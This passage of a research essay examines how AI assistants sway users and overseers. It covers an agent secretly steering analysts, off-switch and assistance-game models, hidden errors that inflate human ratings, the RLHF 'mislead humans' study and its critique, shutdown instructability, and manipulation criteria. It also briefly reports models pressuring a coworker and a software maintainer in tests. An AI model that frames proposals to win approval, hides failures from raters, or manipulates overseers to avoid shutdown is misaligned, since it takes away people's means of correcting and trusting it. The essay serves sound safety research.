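| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in the farms' levels | Compare the farms' changes over time |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
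| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Nobody told the participants about the coin flip, and none of them guessed.

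On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it. In Oberman's model, the probability $\varepsilon$ of following the advice is 0.72, because $0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.5 = 0.86$, so the coin in effect determined nearly three-quarters of the decisions. When participants had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

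Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the AI agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the AI agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned it at all. Experts were bad at noticing this kind of influence before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did. The students admitted using the price, but the estate agents mostly said they had used their professional judgment.

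The results for the final recommendation were weaker. The agent's lean shifted it by 17 points ($p = 0.069$) and raised by 23 points the share of people who recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate ($p = 0.110$). Neither result was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. But in an analysis the researchers had not preregistered, the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may therefore have affected the recommendation mainly through the earlier steps, though a result from only 50 people needs to be replicated.

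KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the data. Almost any test would detect a gap of 72 points, so the delay matters little for the main result.

The artificial set-up matters more. The agent was told to take a side, the study used a single task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agent without such instructions might argue less firmly, but it wouldn't be neutral. When the researchers ran one without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

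The agent was also useful. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who avoided the agent to keep an independent view would probably have made more mistakes.

### Persuaded, deferring or indifferent

The least worrying explanation for the 86% would be that participants were indifferent. Someone who thinks two measures of productivity are equally good loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. This fits the 39% of decisions in which participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. It fits the switching less well, because people who had taken a side presumably had some preference, though some of those preferences may have been slight. The switching figure also probably rests on only a few dozen cases, because the agent gave its view first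 in 77% of decisions.

Even when an analyst doesn't mind which steps the agent takes, those steps can decide something the analyst cares about. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and yield per unit of cost by 2%, and the board's threshold is 3% to 4%. The agent's choice of measure then determines whether the service survives. The analyst might have no preference between the measures but would probably care whether the service closes.

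The other explanations are that participants deferred to an agent they thought competent, or that its arguments convinced them. Repeating the arguments could be a sign of persuasion, but somebody who went along with the agent to save time would probably also repeat them if asked for a reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave the question open.

A group that saw the agent's choices without any arguments would help separate deference from persuasion. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using reasoning questions in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Conversations with an AI moved people substantially more than a line that only stated its answer. The agent's arguments therefore probably had some influence on the analysts too, although the analysts' task differed from a puzzle with one right answer.

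Expertise may protect people better against an agent's mistakes than against its defensible choices. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task up and checked the output, but finished less. In the analysts' trial, research experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. That trial's 50 participants are too few to show that expertise makes no difference. Expertise could plausibly help less there, though, because an expert who checks the agent's work can catch an invalid solution but will find no error in a defensible choice.

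### Influence while writing and planning

An assistant can change what its user thinks without recommending anything. In experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in 2026, people wrote about social issues with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them didn't notice the bias. Reading similar suggestions as plain text had less effect, so the shift came partly from writing with the tool.

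Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. A writer who knows the tool is biased still has to work out which of their opinions came from it. The analysts would have had the same difficulty, since many of them probably had no view on how to weight the farms until the agent offered one.

A career-planning trial found that people who reflected on their careers with an AI agent ended up less committed to their plans and more doubtful than people who did the same exercises in a written survey, an effect that nobody seems to have wanted. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines 17,930 turns of conversation from two studies of the agent, which was built on GPT-4o. The survey asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful.

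That last result is a correlation, and people with more doubts would also have hesitated more. But it fits Bratman's account, in which a plan is useful partly because the person who made it doesn't keep reconsidering it. Each time an agent asks whether someone has decided, it gives them another chance to reconsider, even if it has no preference about the outcome.

### Wrong, personalised and selective advice

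Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. For each student, the assistant argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, which they had been unsure about.

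In the first experiment, the 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right four times persuaded 95% of students to switch answers on the fifth question. An assistant that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61%, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. Across all the assistants, average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

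In the four experiments, when people got feedback on the answers, they went along with a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, showing no sign of having learned which to trust. Even with feedback, students could tell that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had told the assistant to mislead them.

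Users' ratings of an assistant may not reveal its influence either. In the financial decisions Sabour and colleagues studied, 86.8% of people called the secretly hostile assistant helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026).

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, the 240 participants ranked three comparable pharmaceutical stocks as investments, discussed them with an AI and then ranked them again. The AI argued for an order that the researchers had assigned in advance. Adapting its tone to the participant's personality did not reliably change the rankings. Relating the same evidence to the participant's circumstances and values raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking.

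People who began further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This shows that people can doubt an adviser and still end up closer to its position. It doesn't show that disagreement made them more open to influence, because they also had more room to move.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that sometimes offers no advice. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions and never learned whether they or the AI had been right. One assistant advised on every decision, while the other told people that it advised selectively and gave no advice on some decisions. Withholding advice on some decisions made people who considered themselves financial experts more likely to accept the advice the assistant did give, and tended to make other people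 less likely to accept it.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to the effort of reconciling their own firm views with each recommendation. This becomes tiring, and an assistant that gives advice less often requires less of that effort. Experts using the assistant that always gave advice accepted less of it as the session went on, although all of it was appropriate.

The researchers chose at random when the assistant would stay silent, so its advice was no better than the other assistant's. A developer would want an assistant to stay silent when it is likely to be wrong, and the experts' extra trust would then be reasonable. But the trial suggests that an assistant could gain some of that trust just by seeming selective.

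### Measuring reliance without a right answer

Researchers usually judge whether people depend too much on AI by checking its advice against the truth. Over-reliance means accepting the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. If $F$ means that the person follows the advice, the two rates are

$$P(F \mid \text{AI wrong}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{not } F \mid \text{AI right})$$

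Anyone with an answer key can calculate both for the questions that Jones and colleagues used, but there is no answer key for whether to weight farms by their production. The analysts' choices therefore can't count as over-reliance, however often the analysts follow the agent, and a reviewer looking for errors would accept all of them.

The coin flip gets round this by comparing people with each other. For options $A$ and $B$, it measures

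$$D = P(\text{choose } A \mid \text{agent favours } A) - P(\text{choose } A \mid \text{agent favours } B)$$

$D$ was 0.72 in the analysts' trial. Measuring it doesn't require a right answer, only an agent whose lean the researcher can set. But $D$ shows how much the agent changed people's decisions, not whether the change was bad. If every analyst were indifferent, a $D$ of 1 would harm none of them. Measuring $D$ also takes a trial with many people, so it doesn't show which of an individual analyst's decisions came from the agent.

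### Choosing what to show an impressionable person

When there is a right answer, a system can account for its effect on the user in its plans. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls people impressionable if their answers depend on how the AI presents its advice. Many earlier methods for deciding when to consult a person assume that what the screen shows doesn't affect the person's answer.

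In this method, the AI makes a prediction $y_M$ about a case $x$. The system then decides whether to accept it ($r = 0$) or consult a person ($r = 1$). If it consults someone, it also chooses a signal $s$ to show them, such as a confidence score or a warning. The person answers $y_H$, and a rule $g$ combines the two answers. The loss to minimise is

$$(1-r)\,\ell(y_M, y) + r\big[\ell(g(y_M, y_H), y) + c\big], \qquad y_H \sim P(\cdot \mid x, s)$$

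where $y$ is the truth, $\ell$ measures error and $c$ is the cost of consulting. The second expression is the human response model, which here depends on the signal.

Suppose an AI is wrong about 20% of a certain kind of scan. A doctor who sees its answer with a high confidence score copies it, so the final answer is still wrong 20% of the time and the hospital has paid for a consultation. A doctor who sees only a request to look carefully is wrong 12% of the time. Consulting the doctor is then worthwhile if it costs less than 8% of what an error costs, but only if the doctor is shown the request alone. A method that treated the doctor's error rate as fixed at 12% could easily show the answer and confidence score instead, and the consultation would not reduce errors.

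Gao and colleagues learn the response model from records of past collaboration. The model can be wrong about individual people as long as it gives roughly the right average loss for the policies being compared. The records must include enough examples of every signal, and people must keep responding to the signals as they did before.

One test used a simulator fitted to a dataset of more than 30,000 real interactions. On a sarcasm-detection task with no penalty for consulting the simulated people, one version of the method reached 80.6% accuracy while consulting them on only 10% of cases. A comparison method that altered the AI's displayed confidence and consulted them on every case reached 73.3%. The simulated people had already given a first answer in every case, so the 10% counts only further consultations.

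The method also creates a risk because it optimises what the person sees. If overstating the AI's confidence leads to more accurate final answers, the formula favours overstating it, and it doesn't account for whether the person has an accurate picture of the AI. A developer could measure error differently, such as by lost sales, and the same calculation would find the signals that lead to the most sales. The method needs a true answer to learn from, so it doesn't directly help with choices like the analysts'.

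### When many people use the same assistant

One analyst who takes the agent's suggestion on a close call may do no harm, but hundreds of analysts taking the same suggestion from the same model could. In IT之家's report on the analysts' trial, the researchers warn of a false consensus, in which teams that seem to have reached the same conclusion separately have all followed one set of defaults.

Suppose every team uses an agent with the same lean, and its influence on each team is as strong as in the trial. If the lean could have gone either way and the teams otherwise choose independently, the correlation between any two teams' choices is $\rho = 0.72^2$, or about 0.52. The number of independent opinions that $n$ teams are worth is then

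$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten teams provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent opinions, and a hundred provide about as much as 1.9. Adding teams hardly helps because their results mostly reflect the same chance outcome. Someone who counted a hundred matching reports as a hundred pieces of evidence would be far too confident. The real correlation is probably lower, since agents without orders may push less hard and teams use different models.

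Human analysts disagree a good deal when they work without a shared assistant. *Same Data, Divergent Results* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a project in which more than 450 researchers reanalysed the data from 100 published papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original effect size, though 74% reached the same conclusion. Readers can see from this disagreement how much a finding depends on the analyst's choices. If everybody used the same assistant's defaults, findings would depend on those choices just as much, but readers would no longer have the disagreement to alert them.

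However, some human disagreement is worth losing because it comes from political bias. When researchers analysed a shared dataset on immigration and support for social policy, their opinions about immigration influenced their findings. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents an anti-immigration view before they analysed the same question, and their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Agents may therefore remove some of their users' political bias from an analysis, but they may also add the model's own leanings, including the undisclosed values described earlier.

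The use of coding agents varies by field. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. It found that 20% used coding agents regularly, and 86% of those used Claude Code. Among economists, 39% used coding agents. These figures are probably high because the survey recruited people for a study that offered access to Claude, though use has presumably grown since.

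*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, extends the concern from research to society. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to work, vote, fight and create. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less need to respond to what people want. Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it, so people could lose control without any AI seeking power or deceiving anyone. Delegating judgment is part of this process, because people who rely on AI to know what is going on are less able to notice that they are losing influence and to object.

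One reply to the worry that people could gradually lose influence is that they would have AI assistants on their side. If each assistant served its user, people could ask whether their influence was shrinking and what to do about it, and they would get better advice than any earlier generation had. They could also compare models from rival companies. On this view, the danger comes from assistants that don't serve their users, and solving that problem would also address most of the risk of gradual loss.

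This is a serious reply, and the low rate of flawed analyses with Claude Code partly supports it. But it holds only if users can judge whether their assistant is serving their interests, and the analysts misjudged even how much their own assistant had influenced them. Access to rival models helps only if the models lean in different directions and people consult more than one. However, the trial is weak evidence about a whole society, since it lasted an hour and concerned choices that few participants had reason to care about. People may well defend their own wages or votes more firmly than a method of weighting farms.

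## When the person influenced is the overseer

An overseer approves, corrects or stops an AI system to keep it safe. The analysts who mostly adopted whatever their agent favoured were deciding the future of a farm advisory service, whereas an overseer decides what the AI itself may do. An AI that influences its overseer therefore weakens the check on everything else it does, including its influence on other people.

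An overseer's approval is evidence that an action is safe only if they would have been less likely to approve a bad one. Suppose 60% of the actions an AI proposes are good. If the overseer approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, 93% of the approved actions are good, since $0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.93$. If the overseer approves 90% of both kinds, 60% of the approved actions are good, the same share as among all the proposals. In the second case, the overseer still rejects one proposal in ten and may well feel that they are doing their job.

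### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would have a reason to let someone stop it. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. It can take the action without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what $U$ is. The person's choice depends on $U$.

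If $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, acting at once or switching off.

Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 5 = 0.4$. If the overseer allows 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones, waiting is worth

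$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 2.16 - 0.20 = 1.96$$

so the robot gains 1.56 by deferring. Now suppose the AI frames its proposals in a way that leads the overseer to allow 90% of bad actions too. Waiting is then worth $2.16 - 1.80 = 0.36$, slightly less than acting alone. The off switch still works and the proposed actions are the same, but the overseer now does no more good than a fault that blocks one action in ten at random.

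Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about treating the person as an ordinary part of the environment. If the person allows the action with a fixed probability $p$, regardless of the action's value, then waiting is worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. A planner that models the person as part of the environment must therefore represent how the person's choice depends on the action's value. Otherwise, it gains nothing by deferring.

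In the example, deferring stays better than acting alone until the overseer allows 88% of bad actions, so the AI can still have an incentive to defer when oversight is quite poor. The person still loses 0.02 for each extra percentage point of bad actions allowed. An AI that shares the person's goals would avoid the misleading framing, because it lowers the value of deferring by 1.6. An AI rewarded for approval has an incentive to use the framing, because it raises the approval rate from 58% to 90%. A path through the person's judgment creates this kind of incentive.

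If the overseer never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Here waiting would be worth 2.4. A robot that is certain of $U$ has no such reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that not deferring is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not let the toddler switch it off.

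They calculated the incentive by assuming that people make random errors, mostly when little is at stake, and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. Both versions treat the overseer's error rate as fixed, but in the example above, the AI's framing changes that rate.

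### When the AI and the overseer know different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

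| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4, because legacy code now runs on version 1.0, where the person would have refused it. So even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what they want, the assistant acts without asking half the time under the best arrangement.

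If the assistant could say which code it had, the person would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always defer. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows. It also loses nothing by never deferring if it knows everything the person knows. The second result is worrying for highly capable AI, which may have more sensors than its overseers and process information faster.

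Between those extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks a person who sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Limited communication can have a similar effect. In some of Garber and colleagues' games, the assistant goes from always asking to hardly ever asking when it is allowed one extra message.

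These results assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, that there is only one round, and that both sides know the rules and have the same payoff. Garber and colleagues don't know how often situations like their examples occur in practice. In the model, bypassing the person is good for them by definition, because both sides are trying to maximise the same payoff. But a real payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, and an assistant maximising it could bypass them when it shouldn't.

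### Interfering with what the overseer sees

An assistant that does ask may still control what the person sees before they answer. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that fully shares the person's goals. The assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if the second can be produced from the first by deleting parts of it or adding noise, but the first cannot be produced from the second in this way.

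Interference of this kind can be benign. In one example, a person asks for a list of available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with their other software. It can't send them a message, but it can hide items on the list, so it hides the versions that won't work. The person picks one of the others without needing to know the assistant filtered the list. In this game, every optimal pair of policies involves interference.

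A short summary can be benign too. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth nothing, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual shows which is better and by how much, while a summary shows only which is better. If people make more mistakes when less seems to be at stake, they may choose better with the summary. Under a standard formula for such mistakes, the expected value of the person's choice is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The gain is small, and it depends on people making mistakes in the way the formula assumes.

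In another example, the assistant is trying to learn which of two types of computer a person prefers, but both available machines are the same type. It makes one look like the other type and observes which one the person picks. What it learns helps it choose for them later, so the interference serves the person's goals, but it is harder to defend because the assistant has shown them something false.

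Emmons and colleagues also prove when interference is unnecessary. If the person responds in the best way, the assistant can always act optimally without interfering, provided it has no private information or can tell the person everything it knows without penalty. If the person might choose only what looks best at the moment, as in the computer example, they also need a way to tell the assistant their preferences. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because real communication takes time and people misunderstand it.

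It also matters whether the person knows the assistant's policy. Someone who knows that the assistant hides only incompatible versions learns more from the filtered list than from the full one. When Emmons and colleagues judge whole policies instead of single actions, they find that some optimal solution never requires interference. A person who knows the policy can also keep their beliefs calibrated, so that things they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But real overseers, like chatbot users, seldom know the AI's policy. To them, a list without the incompatible versions looks the same as a list without the versions the AI would rather they didn't choose.

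An assistant that shares the person's goals can also have a reason to reveal its failures. Suppose it tries to install some software, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where someone has turned off the error log. The person then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without the log, the person's best choice is not to run the experiment, which gives 0. With the log on, they run the experiment only if the installation worked, which gives an expected value of 0.5, so the assistant turns the log back on.

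### Raters with a partial view

Training on human ratings can reward the opposite behaviour. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider raters who see only part of what an AI did and have to guess the rest. If $\vec{s}$ is everything that happened, $o(\vec{s})$ is what the rater saw and $G$ is the true worth of a sequence of events, the rater's estimate is

$$G_{obs}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\vec{s}))}\big[G(\vec{s}\,')\big]$$

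where $B$ is the rater's belief about what happened, given what they saw. Standard training on human feedback favours the policy with the highest average $G_{obs}$, even if another has a higher average $G$.

Lang and colleagues also use the example of an AI installing software. In a simplified version, suppose success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, a failure with a hidden message is worth −3 and not trying is worth 0. The installation works half the time. An AI that leaves errors visible achieves an average value of 1, and raters give it an average score of 1. An AI that hides errors achieves an average value of only 0.5. But a rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the AI hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks an empty log conceals a failure with probability $p$, they score it at $-3p$, and the AI that hides errors gets an average score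 of $2 - 1.5p$. Training therefore favours hiding errors unless the rater thinks at least two-thirds of empty logs conceal a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The AI gets better ratings than the truly best policy would, while making raters overestimate its work by more. The other failure is overjustification, in which the AI does worse to keep raters from underestimating it. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going over last week's work. The supervisor gets a more accurate picture of the student's progress, but the two have no time left to plan what comes next.

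Their main theorem is that when training favours a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that feedback is unlimited, and that raters tend to choose whatever they believe is better, according to the usual formula. It doesn't predict how often training will go wrong. Raters who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback even if they saw nothing, because they could work out how well that policy does on average.

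Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Accounting for the raters' limited view led to the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary training never found the best policy. In the fourth simulation, the ratings fitted more than one account of what the rater wanted, so even unlimited feedback would not have shown which was right.

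### A test with human evaluators

The often-cited paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on human feedback affects the people who check an AI's work. The experiment used two language models with about seven billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. In the question task, the reward came from a model that predicted human judgments, based in one version on judgments of similar answers and in the other on general comparisons between chatbots. A program earned reward by passing the two simplest tests for its problem, because the evaluators also tended to rely on simple tests.

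Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Nobody told either group whether the output came from before or after the feedback training. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

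| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model's wrong answers contained fewer contradictions and more convincing invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain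 the result.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that major bugs in the training set-up may account for much of the effect. In a longer account on the forum LessWrong, they report that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), when the passages averaged about 5,000. The answering model therefore usually lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. When they ran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

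The critics then repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. This time accuracy rose along with the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the new model and prompt, accuracy fell sharply, though training no longer reduced it. So the missing text mattered a great deal, but the model or prompt probably did too. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, and they tested their corrections on only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the cuts affected about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

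The original researchers replied that training software commonly cuts texts, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people without time to check long documents. On that reading, the experiment is close to the case Lang and colleagues analyse, in which the source of the reward can't see the evidence. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers from these models, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect. The critics don't dispute the underlying incentive, and Carroll also worked on the study of chatbots that learned to target users whose approval was easy to win.

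*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, up 48% from before. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These four measures cover what the model wrote, so they don't show how often it misled readers.

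### Why obeying a stop command is not enough

In the worked example, the AI obeyed every stop command before and after it changed its framing. The value of deferring fell from 1.96 to 0.36 only because the overseer gave fewer of those commands when they were needed. The AI would therefore pass a test that checks whether it stops when someone presses the off switch.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot trained to keep people talking. The chatbot could ignore a request to stop, for example by opening a new chat window, or it could steer the conversation so that the user never makes the request. To rule out both, the paper defines a property called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions.

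The first is obedience. If $H = 0$ means that the person asks the AI to shut down and $S = 0$ means that it does, then

$$P^{\pi}\big(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)\big) = 1$$

The term $do(H = 0)$ means the request is made regardless of what led up to it. The chatbot that talks its user out of ever making the request can therefore satisfy this condition perfectly.

The second condition is that the AI ensures the person is vigilant, which means that they ask for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse on average, given what they can observe:

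$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid \text{what the person observes}] < \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid \text{what the person observes}] \;\Rightarrow\; H = 0$$

Here $U$ is the outcome's value to the person and $U_{S=0}$ is what that value would be if the AI shut down. The average depends on what the AI will do, not on what it has led the person to expect. An AI that deceived or threatened the person into leaving it on would violate this condition. A vigilant person may ask for shutdown more often than necessary.

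An AI could meet both conditions and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it had taken over a hospital's power supply so that nobody else could run it, even a vigilant person might never dare to switch the AI off. The third condition, caution, therefore requires that shutting the AI down leaves people no worse off on average than some neutral level, written $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

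Together, the conditions guarantee that the AI does no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI does. So the result is at least as good as always shutting down, and caution means that always shutting down is at least neutral.

An AI could also stop at the right times without obeying anyone. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user values, and then does the opposite of what they asked. The user gets the right outcome but isn't in control. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would fail them, but one that left their judgment alone and followed their instructions would not.

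Vigilance is demanding because the person must ask for shutdown every time it is needed. The careful overseer in the worked example, who lets through 10% of bad actions, would not qualify. A developer would also need to know the person's true values to check vigilance or caution exactly, and anyone who knew those values could build an AI to pursue them directly.

Colleagues and others with no formal role in overseeing an AI can also make decisions that check it. In some of Anthropic's simulations in the summer of 2026, models steered a coworker. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to pressure the maintainer of a real software project.

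Shutdown instructability also allows influence unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person has no reason to switch it off, because on balance they are better off with it running. The AI could change their mood, their preferences or their instructions on any other subject and still meet all three conditions, as long as it did enough good to outweigh the harm.

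## Telling acceptable influence from manipulation

An AI assistant is useful only if it has some influence on people. A tutoring program that chooses the next maths exercise, for example, is meant to change what students believe about maths. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use a similar program to argue against treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Researchers have proposed several tests for deciding which influence is wrong.

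Three cases help to compare them. In the first, a self-driving car edges towards the next lane to make the driver there slow down. In the second, a health app tells a user who has skipped a run that they have let themselves down, and the user feels guilty enough to go. In the third, an assistant argues for one of two defensible methods, using only true statements. A coin flip decided which method it would favour, as in the analysts' trial, and the assistant doesn't mention this.

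### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Influence is covert to the degree that the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them. They cite a definition of harm in which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off overall without it.

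| | Car | Health app | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, if the driver's speed affects its reward | Yes, if it earns reward for completed workouts | Only through training to follow instructions |
| Intent | Yes, if it plans through the driver's response | Yes, if it uses guilt because guilt works | Yes, if it is trying to win the user over |
| Covertness | Partial, since the driver sees the move but may not know its purpose | Low, since most people recognise a guilt trip | High, since the user doesn't know about the coin flip |
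| Harm | A delay, or a benefit if it prevents a crash | Some distress, perhaps outweighed by better health | None if the user is indifferent between the methods |

No single row is enough to identify manipulation. The tutoring program also has an incentive to change beliefs, so an incentive is mainly useful as a sign of where manipulation might develop. The incentive may come from the training data as well as the objective, because a model trained to imitate human writing does better if it also imitates the manipulation in that writing. If intent were left out, accidents would count as manipulation, such as when a system happens to mislead someone while trying actions at random.

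Harm is a difficult test for manipulation because it requires a judgment about what is good for people. It also requires a baseline for comparison, as the example of the courteous car did. Some influence may also be beneficial and still bypass thought. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort.

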